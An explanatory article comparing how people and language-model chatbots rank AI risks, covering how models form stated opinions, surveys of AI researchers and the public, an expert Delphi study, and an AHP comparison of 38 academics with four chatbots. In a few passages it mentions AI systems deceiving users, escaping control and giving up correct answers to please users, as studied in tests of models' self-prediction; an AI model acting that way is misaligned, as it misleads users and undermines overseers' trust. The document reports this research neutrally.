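# Do people and language models agree about the risks of AI?

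## What it means to compare human and model judgements of AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause many kinds of harm, including leaks of personal data, job losses, computer attacks and, at the extreme, human extinction. Researchers have surveyed the public and specialists about which of these harms matter most, and some now ask the same questions of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The answers from people and models largely cover the same risks but rank them differently, and they vary less between models than between people.

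That answer is based on a few direct comparisons, most of them small. It also needs careful interpretation, because chatbots and people produce their answers to "which AI risk matters most?" in different ways, and because the question can mean several things.

### How a model comes to state an opinion

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate the probability of every possible next word or part of a word in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build one. They collect text from across the internet, then clean and filter it. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. The result is a base model, which continues a text much as its training text would. Given the opening of a magazine article on the dangers of AI, it will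 continue with the dangers that such articles tend to list. A model's later statements about AI therefore draw on what journalists, academics and novelists have written about it.

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Developers train it on example answers, then reward the outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the rest. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposes in *The persona selection model* that pre-training leaves a model able to simulate many human-like characters, and that post-training refines one of them, a knowledgeable and helpful "Assistant", whose replies the user reads. A chatbot's opinion about AI risk would then be whatever such a character would plausibly say. Anthropic is confident that this theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how complete it is or whether it will hold as post-training becomes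 more extensive.

Post-training can also push a model's opinions further to one side than its training data would suggest. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%, and trained three small open models on them using five sequences of methods. Each model's score was the share of its answers that matched the first group's majority, out of those that matched either group's. If training had only reproduced the mixture, a set with 70% Democratic answers would have given a score of 0.7. On questions covered in training, the scores were generally further from 0.5 than the mixtures were. Most of this excess disappeared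 when the models reasoned before answering, but they still leaned the same way.

Liu and colleagues also found that the lean passed to other models trained on the first models' outputs, even when those outputs contained no opinion questions. Developers do train models on one another's outputs, so this is one way chatbots from different companies could come to sound alike. The experiment shows that a lean can spread this way, but it is unknown how much such training has shaped any commercial chatbot's view of AI risk.

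Base and post-trained versions of a model also differ in how well they stand in for people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares three such pairs on an American survey about economics. The base models were better at reproducing individual respondents' answers, while the post-trained versions were generally better when asked directly for the distribution of opinion. A chatbot is a post-trained model with additions such as filters and web access, so a researcher who uses chatbots as a panel of individuals is using the version less suited to simulating them.

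The prompt and chance also shape the reply. The prompt, the text that the user types, sets the wording of the question and often the permitted answers. Chance matters because the model supplies probabilities for the next word and the software draws each word at random according to them, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the same question five times at each available reasoning setting. In 72% of the combinations of model and setting, all the runs named the same most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

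Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, traced some of this variation to the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A study that asks a chatbot only once therefore gets one reply from a range of possible replies and cannot measure how wide that range is.

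### Stated priorities and beliefs

The judgements these studies collect are most safely described as stated priorities, meaning how important a person or a model says a risk is, as distinct from how either acts. Economists have long separated people's stated preferences, which are what they say they prefer, from their revealed preferences, which are what they choose when choosing means giving something up. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its choices in concrete situations.

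Models' stated values can differ from their choices, as people's do, but the size of the gap depends on how one measures it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that models' stated values matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much more closely when the models could answer "neutral" to the abstract questions. But when the scenarios allowed neutral answers, many models repeatedly chose "depends" or "equal preference", and the match fell to around zero or below.

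It is harder to say whether a model has beliefs at all. Smolin and Wilder use a philosophical standard under which a system has a belief if assuming that it does predicts its behaviour well. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They inferred the model's supposed degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the outputs in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simply asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did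 much worse.

This is decent evidence that a capable model's stated probability is more than noise. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether that probability should be called a "belief". All their cases also had a factual answer, such as whether someone is the werewolf. Facts alone can't settle which risk matters most, because the answer depends partly on values. The result therefore lends more support to a model's stated probability of a cyberattack than to its claim that ethics matters less than jobs.

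Some AI risks concern the conduct of AI systems themselves, such as deceiving users or escaping control, but models seem to have little inside knowledge of how they behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how well models predict their own behaviour on nine sets of tests, including tests of lying under pressure and of giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Models given only a description of the situation predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.16 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. A chatbot that rates the danger of deceptive AI is therefore probably drawing on a general picture of AI assistants, with little private knowledge to add. Kauk makes the broader point, about his own data,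 that "model outputs are not beliefs".

### Four questions inside one

Studies use "which risk matters most" to mean at least four different things. Likelihood is the chance that a harm happens within some period. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Worry is how much it troubles the respondent. Priority is where additional time or money for action or research should go, which depends on what others are already doing and whether more effort would help.

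Suppose a survey respondent, Maria, compares two risks over the next five years, fraud by cloned voices and an epidemic from a germ that someone designed with AI's help. She ranks fraud as more likely, since it is almost certain and she gives the epidemic one chance in a hundred, but she ranks the epidemic as more severe because it could kill millions. She worries more about fraud because a cloned voice talked her father out of his savings. Yet she thinks the next public money should go to preventing the epidemic, because banks already spend heavily against fraud. Her answers are consistent, but if a researcher compared her answer about worry with a chatbot's answer that the epidemic is more severe, people and machines would seem to disagree.

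Real experts do shift in this way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. The 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th when the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, and 20th by severity. Part of that gap may come from differences in who answered, because every expert chose top concerns from the whole list but rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

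The severity scores in that study take likelihood into account. Experts spread probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and a risk's score is the average level weighted by those probabilities. Two risks can therefore have the same score but different chances of catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" (AI systems able to deceive, design weapons or break into computers) and "competitive dynamics" (the race among developers and states) both scored 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance, though the margins of error overlap.

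Risk ratings alone cannot settle which risks to act on first. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume sensible, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. Their estimate for environmental harm under the same assumption was 12%. Someone deciding where to spend money might start with competitive dynamics because the estimate fell so steeply, or might look for better remedies for environmental harm because a 12% chance would remain.

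### Four kinds of agreement

"People and models agree" can also mean several things. They may agree on which risks exist, how those risks rank, how large they are, or how much respondents differ among themselves. Agreement on one of these is weak evidence of agreement on the others.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) shows this most clearly, though its subject is far from AI risk. It compares 105 models with people on requests such as naming a fruit or a tree. In the 14 categories with full human data, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that some person had also given, but models and people had the same favourite in only 5. The models' votes were also more concentrated, with their top answer taking 75% on average, compared with 34% for the people's. Comparisons of risk judgements tend to find the same pattern.

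A comparison of how people and models rank risks can cover only the top risk or the whole list. In *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025), 38 academics and four chatbots both ranked data privacy and security first among six challenges, but the academics ranked ethics second and the chatbots ranked economic disruption second. Researchers often summarize a comparison of whole rankings with a rank correlation, a number from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

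Agreement on the size of risks is a stricter standard than agreement on their order, since two respondents can rank three risks identically while one gives them chances of 40%, 20% and 10% and the other 4%, 2% and 1%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports close agreement on size, with models told to answer as specialists coming within 6% of human experts' probabilities on average.

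Spread is the easiest to overlook, because averages don't show it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines a survey item that 31 models each answered 20 times in the role of each of 30 real respondents. For 29 of the models, the average answers varied less between roles than the real people's answers did. Averaging 20 answers removes some variation, but that cannot explain the most extreme case, a model that answered "2" in 552 of 560 draws. Its mean of 1.99 was close to the human mean of 2.07, but its answers showed almost none of the differences between people. On AI risk itself, Kauk found that models' estimates of the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power were about a fifth as spread out as AI researchers' answers to the same question.

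The similarity of models' answers should be measured against a fair baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models' open-ended writing is strikingly uniform. The original work had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so much of the uniformity it measured was what any set of answers to the same prompt has in common. Some uniformity remained after correcting for this. People's answers to the same question are a better baseline, and both Kauk's study and the census of one-word answers include them.

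### Three ways of asking

Researchers ask about AI risk in three main ways. They can give respondents a fixed list of risks to rank or compare, ask them to write their own list, or ask for a number, such as the probability of a catastrophe by a certain year.

The form of the answers limits which kinds of agreement a comparison can detect. When people and chatbots rank a fixed list of risks, they cannot disagree about which risks exist, and a risk missing from the list can never come first. Having respondents write their own lists tests whether they think of the same risks, but someone must then decide whether "misuse" in one answer and "criminals using AI" in another are the same thing. Numerical estimates are best for comparing how large respondents think a risk is and how widely their answers vary, but an estimate for a single risk doesn't show how it ranks against the others.

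The form of a question affects people's answers as well as models'. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers using two of the forms. When the researchers chose from a ready-made list of harms, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When an open question asked the same researchers for the one thing that most worried them, they most often mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 4.0% brought up privacy, even though the use of data without consent had ranked near the top of the list. The two questions differed in more than form, since the list let people tick several harms and the open question asked for a single worry.

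## Choosing the people: what the public, AI researchers and risk experts rank highest

Different groups of people worry about different AI risks, so the choice of group can affect how closely people and chatbots appear to agree. Researchers have surveyed the public, scientists who work on AI and specialists in its risks, as well as narrower professions such as lung specialists. The British public and the AI scientists chose the same top three harms from a ready-made list. The risk specialists, who judged severity over five years, ranked dangerous capabilities, the AI race and weapons highest. No harm labelled "jobs" or "ethics" came first in any of these rankings.

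### AI researchers and the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues found their 4,260 AI researchers through a website where scientists post papers before formal publication. They identified 165,226 people who had posted work there on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. About 7.6% of those invited started it, and the team analysed answers from about 4%. Those who replied may care more about AI's effects on society than those who did not. The sample was 81% male. Because 77% worked in universities or research organisations, the results are less informative about the staff of AI companies.

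To compare these researchers with the public, the team reused questions from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Both surveys asked how AI could have "a negative impact on people's lives" and let respondents tick harms on a list. Both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

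O'Donovan and colleagues expected the two groups to differ markedly and were surprised that their top-ranked risks matched. The comparison is rough because it sets British residents in 2023 beside researchers in 92 countries a year later. Researchers working in the UK answered much like the rest, so nationality is a less likely explanation for any remaining differences.

The two groups disagreed far more about whether AI will do more harm than good, which a study comparing only their top three harms would have missed. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits would outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks would outweigh the benefits, against 28% of the public. Among the public, 36% did not believe AI would have any positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

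Other surveys also find AI scientists more hopeful than the public. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose work O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The scientists were much less likely to be sceptical of AI (9.5% against 25.3%). They were about twice as likely to see both high risks and high benefits (40.9% against 21.2%), so their optimism does not mean they overlook the risks. The Pew Research Center compared the public with 1,013 AI experts and again found the experts more optimistic, though both groups wanted more regulation.

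O'Donovan and colleagues' survey asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them. Even the most common worry appeared in only about a tenth of the 3,718 answers. Jobs came fourth, with 7.1%, behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation. The public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), general effects on society (5.2%), hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%) ranked lower. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, received 3.4%, and ethics in general 2.4%.

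O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety research, which they say concentrates on speculative, long-term dangers. They also criticise a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction, arguing that asking for a forecast leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

Their own question is limited too, because it records only each person's greatest worry. A researcher who ranks extinction second counts the same as one who finds the idea absurd. The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted existential risk separately from three other categories: alignment and control (whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control, 4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), and people's loss of agency or meaning (1.0%). Together, the four categories total about 10%, roughly level with malicious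 use, though this may be a little high because one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

The make-up of the sample also affects the ranking. Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%) but were only 18% of the respondents. With equal numbers of men and women, bias would have reached about 6%, not far behind jobs. Researchers in companies named jobs slightly more often than other researchers did (9% against 7%). About half the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, was inevitable. They were more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who doubted that AGI would come (5% against 1%).

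Many people can also share a concern that hardly any of them rank first. More than 65% of the researchers wanted to limit the text and images that companies use to train AI, either by requiring the creator's permission or by letting creators opt out, but only 1.1% named training data as their greatest worry.

### Present harms and future catastrophe

The low score for existential risk among AI researchers fits what experiments have found among the public. In April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and the UK, which the University of Zurich describes in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. They tested whether warnings of a distant catastrophe make people less alert to existing problems. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while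 others read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

The warnings made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions by AI systems and job losses. This is stronger evidence than a single poll, because the order held even after the researchers had tried to make some participants more worried about catastrophe.

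The experiments measured worry, so participants may still have thought a catastrophe would be the worst outcome. The published summary mentions bias and job losses together as examples of present harms, so it doesn't show which of the two worries people more.

### Specialists in AI risk

The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks quite differently. Each needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. Among those who gave an employer, about 45% worked at universities and only 4% at companies building the most advanced AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the study's team, says the panel included practitioners from financial firms and experts from the British and Korean AI safety institutes. The first round took place in September 2025, and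 the experts could revise their answers in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

The panel may be more worried than AI specialists in general. The team invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Many of the other respondents volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

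Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, one another's comments, and summaries of those comments that a language model had helped write. Their final answers are therefore not completely independent of a language model's output, which also complicates comparing this panel with chatbots. The effect is probably small, since the experts could read the original comments too.

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, has published the five-level scale the experts used to judge severity. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to rate it by the most severe one. A purely financial loss could therefore count as a catastrophe, although $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly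 economic output.

That low threshold helps to explain the high probabilities. The experts first assumed "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks, and gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one tournament had a threshold of 800 million deaths. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the 18 figures can't be added up to get a total, because the categories overlap and one scenario may affect another.

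Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics. Power centralisation followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order means very little. The top five also depends on the measure used. Weapons and cyberattacks had a 21.0% chance of catastrophe, power centralisation 18.0%, and false information 12.8%. Governance failure, the risk that laws and oversight fall behind the technology, had about a 14% chance, higher than false information, but it missed the top five because average severity also counts lesser harms.

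Concern about work became more prominent when the experts assumed that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective measures. Five risks then kept a catastrophe probability above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities, at 12%
- weapons and cyberattacks, at 12%
- environmental harm, at 12%
- inequality and unemployment, at 11%
- power centralisation, at 11%

Inequality and unemployment had not been among the five most severe risks. One expert's explanation was that inequality has deep roots in the economy, and that automation may put some workers out of work while enriching the owners of AI systems. The 11% is rough, because only 66 panel members claimed expertise in this risk, and only 34 did for environmental harm. The experts may also have had quite different measures in mind, since Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "practical" measures short.

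Privacy and discrimination were not among the top five risks for severity or the five that stayed above 10%. Even so, one expert was certain that discrimination would do at least substantial harm, giving it a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm. The expert wrote that biased AI systems were spreading quickly through hiring, credit, healthcare and criminal justice. Substantial and severe harm count as 3 and 4 on the study's scale, so this expert's score was 3.3 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4), which is below the average for any of the top five.

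The definition of catastrophe may have lowered the scores for discrimination and privacy. The top level for discrimination is "systemic oppression at global scale", and for privacy it is a total surveillance state or the loss of privacy worldwide. Both seem much further from present conditions than a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across harms. They also suspect that experts can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social or economic change, which would lower the score for unemployment as well.

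Each expert could name up to three top concerns, and these choices did not depend on this scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each received 21.6%. If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so they agreed to some extent, but almost three-quarters of them left out even the most popular choice. Unemployment, privacy, discrimination and governance failure all missed the top five again.

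Some experts took "most concerned" to mean harms that are already happening. One chose biased decisions in courts and hospitals, scams that use cloned voices, and misinformation, because these needed no speculative breakthroughs. Participants in the Zurich experiments thought about AI in a similar way. Part of the disagreement between the public and the specialists therefore also exists among the specialists, and a smaller panel could easily have produced a different top five.

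### Jobs and ethics across the panels

The best-known difference between people and chatbots concerns jobs and ethics. None of the larger human panels was asked to choose directly between the two, so the table gives the nearest available results.

| Panel | Question | Jobs | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public, 2023 | Tick possible harms on a list | Not in the top four | Use of data without consent in the top three |
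| AI researchers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The same list | Not in the top four | Use of data without consent in the top three |
| The same AI researchers | Name the one greatest worry | 7.1%, in fourth place | Ethics 2.4%; bias 4.5%; privacy 4.0% |
| Risk experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Judge severity over five years | Not in the top five, but an 11% chance of catastrophe with practical measures | No ethics category; discrimination and privacy not in the top five |
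| The same risk experts | Choose up to three top concerns | Not in the top five | Discrimination and privacy not in the top five |
| People in the US and UK, published 2025 (University of Zurich) | Experiments on worry | Job losses cause more worry than catastrophe | Biased decisions cause more worry than catastrophe |

The columns measure different things in different rows. Some people could tick several harms, others had to name a single worry, and severity scores cannot be converted into a share of people who are worried.

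"Ethics" is an especially awkward category because it can include almost any of the other harms. The AI researchers named jobs about three times as often as ethics. If bias counts as an ethical problem, the two are almost equal, with jobs at 7.1% and ethics at 6.9%. Adding privacy would put ethics ahead, at 10.9%. But it would be just as reasonable to add inequality (3.8%) and the loss of skills (2.3%) to jobs, for a total of 13.2%. These sums may count some answers twice, but the order depends on how the answers are grouped.

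The risk experts' list divides the subject in yet another way. It has no item called "ethics", and at least two items cover concerns about work. One includes inequality, automation and worse jobs, and another the declining value of human effort and creativity. A third, power centralisation, includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert who worried mainly about AI's effect on workers could have chosen any of the three, so each was less likely to reach the top five than a single combined item would have been.

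The British public answered in 2023 and the AI researchers in mid-2024, when AI systems could do far less paid work than they can now, so their answers about jobs might be different today. A chatbot tested in 2025 or 2026 has probably learned from newer articles about AI and employment than these people had read, which could explain part of any difference between its answers and theirs.

It is therefore hard to treat the 38 academics who ranked ethics second as representative of people in general. Only the AI researchers answering the open question have separate figures for jobs and ethics under those names, and they put jobs higher, as the chatbots did. This only weakly supports the chatbots' order, because a different definition of ethics easily reverses it. Still, the chatbots may disagree with one group of academics no more than groups of people disagree with each other.

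## Ranking a fixed list: 38 academics and four chatbots

The 38 academics who ranked ethics second took part in a study by Bojan Srđević, of the department of water management at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia. The journal *AI* published it in April 2025 as *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*. Srđević had the academics and four chatbots compare the same six challenges in pairs. Both groups ranked privacy first, but their rankings otherwise have almost nothing in common. The layout of the questionnaire may explain the chatbots' order.

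Srđević used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which turns judgements such as "privacy matters three times as much as jobs" into weights that add up to 1. How reliable those weights are depends on the steps used to calculate them.

### From comparisons to weights

Thomas Saaty developed AHP at the Wharton School in the 1970s. His *How to make a decision* (1990) presents it as a way to make decisions by arranging the relevant factors in a hierarchy. 1000minds' *What is the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP)?*, a guide from a company that promotes a rival method, uses the example of choosing a smartphone. The buyer first weighs camera, storage, looks and price against one another as criteria. The buyer then compares the phones on each criterion, multiplies each phone's scores by the criteria's weights, and adds up the results. Srđević needed only the first step because he wanted a ranking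 of the six challenges themselves.

For each pair, the respondent picks a number from 1 to 9. The odd numbers have standard meanings, and the even numbers fall between them:

- 1: equally important
- 3: moderately more important
- 5: strongly more important
- 7: very strongly more important
- 9: extremely more important

AHP treats the number as a ratio, so 3 means "three times as important". If the first item in the pair is less important, the respondent enters a fraction, such as 1/3.

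Suppose a respondent judges that privacy matters twice as much as ethics and three times as much as jobs, and that ethics matters twice as much as jobs. The answers go into a square table, or matrix, in which each cell shows how many times more important the row is than the column.

| | Privacy | Ethics | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ethics | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Jobs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

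The respondent supplies only the three numbers above the diagonal. The diagonal contains 1s because every item is as important as itself, and each cell below it is the reciprocal of the matching cell above it. A list of *n* items needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for three items and 15 for Srđević's six.

The next step is to find the weights that best fit the table. If a respondent never contradicted themselves, every cell would equal the row's weight divided by the column's weight. Multiplying each cell in a row by its column's weight would then give the row's weight, and adding up the *n* results would give *n* times that weight. Treated as a matrix, the table would therefore multiply the whole set of weights by *n*. A set of numbers that a matrix only rescales is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue.

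Real answers are rarely perfectly consistent, but a table of this kind always has exactly one set of positive weights that add up to 1 and keep their proportions when multiplied by the table. AHP uses these as the respondent's priority weights. The multiplication scales every weight by the same factor, λmax, which equals *n* when the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger when they aren't.

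A simple way to calculate the weights is to multiply the matrix by itself, add up each row, and divide each row's total by the grand total. In the example, the row totals are 18.5 for privacy, 10.17 for ethics and 5.58 for jobs, so privacy receives 54.0% of the importance, ethics 29.7% and jobs 16.3%. Squaring the matrix again changes none of these weights by more than 0.1 percentage points, so the calculation can stop.

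These percentages look more exact than they are. 1000minds, which has a commercial interest in AHP's weaknesses, points out that no theory justifies equating "strongly more important" with 5 or stopping the scale at 9. Suppose the scale overstates the differences, and each ratio should be replaced by its square root, so that 2 becomes 1.41 and 3 becomes 1.73. The weights in the example would then be 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. The order stays the same, but privacy's lead over jobs shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. In an AHP study, the order of the items is usually more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

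Comparisons do have an advantage when the respondent is a language model. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, note that models asked to score things one at a time often bunch their scores around the middle of the scale. Asking which of two risks matters more, and by how much, makes it harder for a model to give every risk the same middling score.

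### Checking for contradictions

The respondent in the example is slightly inconsistent. If privacy matters twice as much as ethics, and ethics twice as much as jobs, then privacy should matter four times as much as jobs, but the respondent said three. AHP measures this inconsistency with the consistency ratio, which takes two steps to calculate.

The first step is the consistency index, which measures how far λmax exceeds the number of items:

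CI = (λmax − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

In the example, λmax is 3.009, so the index is 0.009 divided by 2, or about 0.005. The second step divides this by the random index, which is the average consistency index of tables filled in at random. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, give Saaty's values as 0.58 for three items and 1.24 for six. The consistency ratio in the example is therefore about 0.01, far below the usual limit of 0.10.

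If the respondent had still put privacy above ethics and ethics above jobs, but had called privacy and jobs equally important, the ratio would have been 0.19. If the respondent had instead said that jobs matter three times as much as privacy, the three answers would have formed a circle, and the ratio would have been 0.63. AHP would still have produced weights, with jobs first at 0.38, even though this respondent had said that ethics matters twice as much as jobs.

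A low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with each other. One of Srđević's academics entered 1 in all fifteen cells, reasoning that any aspect of AI left unmanaged could build up into a critical threat, and scored a perfect 0.000. Someone who gave the same answers just to finish the questionnaire would have had the same score.

The rating scale can also cause a high ratio, even when a person's judgments are consistent. In 1000minds' smartphone example, the buyer considers storage five times as important as the camera, and the camera three times as important as looks. Storage should then be fifteen times as important as looks, but the scale stops at 9, so the buyer has to contradict the earlier answers.

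Many people exceed the limit. Han and colleagues asked pairs of law students, trained by an expert in such methods, to choose criteria for legal decisions and weigh them by AHP. The researchers had to discard 12 of the 20 sets of answers as invalid or inconsistent. According to *Improving AHP consistency through cognitive collaboration with large language models* (2025), inconsistent answers often come from a poor understanding of the task, and less often from arithmetic errors.

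### Pooling a group's answers

AHP studies usually combine respondents' answers with a geometric mean, multiplying the *M* numbers together and taking the *M*th root. This suits ratios better than an ordinary average. Suppose one person considers privacy four times as important as jobs and another considers it a quarter as important. Their views cancel out, and the geometric mean of 4 and 1/4 is 1. The ordinary average is 2.125, which would make privacy look more important only because the question named it first.

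Bang and colleagues describe pooling the individual comparisons. Srđević instead calculated each respondent's weights first, then took the geometric mean of the weights for each challenge and rescaled the six means to add up to 1. As a check, he also calculated the weights in four other ways.

In a panel of four, one very low weight can pull the geometric mean well below the ordinary average. If three chatbots gave a challenge a weight of 0.08 and the fourth gave it 0.02, the ordinary average would be 0.065 but the geometric mean would be 0.057. Among 38 people, one such answer would barely change the geometric mean.

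Pooling also makes a divided group look undecided. If one person gives 60% of the weight to privacy and 20% each to ethics and a third risk, and another gives 60% to ethics and 20% each to the other two, their pooled weights are 39% for privacy, 39% for ethics and 22% for the third risk. The pooled weights don't show that each person had a clear favourite.

### The six challenges

Srđević began by asking ChatGPT for ten major challenges to human society connected with the development and use of AI, and then asked it to put them in order of importance. He compiled his own list of six from ChatGPT's answers, other online sources, journal articles, conference papers, and conversations with academics in Europe and the United States. The questionnaire listed them in this order, which he describes as no particular order:

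1. Data privacy and security: protecting the personal information in large datasets from leaks and misuse.
2. Economic disruption: automation that causes unemployment and inequality, and the difficulty of sharing AI's benefits fairly.
3. Ethical and moral considerations: bias, privacy concerns, and uses of AI that may harm individuals or society.
4. Resource and infrastructure limitations: the heavy demand for computing power, which can hold AI back in some regions and widen global inequality.
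5. Social and cultural resistance: clashes between AI and existing norms, including distrust, fear of the unknown, and concern about losing human agency.
6. Regulation and governance: the struggle of governments to keep up with AI and to write rules that prevent misuse while promoting innovation.

In *How to make a decision*, Saaty calls choosing the factors perhaps the most creative task in decision-making. Here the factors were six challenges, and ChatGPT helped to write the list that it later judged, so the list may reflect how chatbots divide up the subject. Srđević reports that none of the academics objected to the list, but they could not add a challenge. Loss of control over AI has no item of its own, and neither do disinformation and cybercrime, which were among the top three harms for both AI researchers and the British public.

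The list also mixes harms that AI may cause with obstacles to its progress. Economic disruption is a harm, while public resistance and a shortage of computing power are mainly obstacles to building and using AI. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might even welcome both obstacles. To rank a harm against an obstacle, a respondent has to decide whether "important" means important for society or for the progress of AI, and the academics and chatbots may have decided differently.

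Some items also overlap. The description of ethics includes "privacy concerns", although privacy has its own item, and inequality appears under both economic disruption and limited resources. An academic who worried mainly about surveillance could reasonably have favoured either ethics or privacy, the top two items in the final human ranking. The academics' high ranking of ethics may therefore partly reflect their concern about privacy.

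### The academics and the chatbots

Srđević sent the questionnaire to 52 people whom he picked at random from his own extended email list. Most were academic colleagues, from 15 countries in Europe and the United States. They worked in engineering, economics, the human sciences and telecommunications, and included professors, researchers and doctoral students. All had some familiarity with AI, but he did not select them for expertise in its risks. Eight did not reply or said that they were unqualified to answer, and 44 returned the questionnaire. He excluded six whose answers were far too inconsistent, which left 38. (The article elsewhere gives the number of participants as 43.)

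The 85% response rate is very high for an emailed survey, probably because the recipients knew the sender. Low response is less of a worry here than in the survey of AI researchers. But the names were picked at random from one professor's contacts, so the sample represents only those contacts. Many of the academics also used chatbots in their daily work. Srđević did not discuss this with them, so it is unclear whether any of them consulted a chatbot about the questionnaire.

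The four chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DedaAI, which was still in development. Srđević gave each the same empty matrix and the same explanation as the academics, and calculated the weights himself. The study ran from August to November 2024. The article names the products but not the model versions behind them, so two of the four may have used the same or closely related models.

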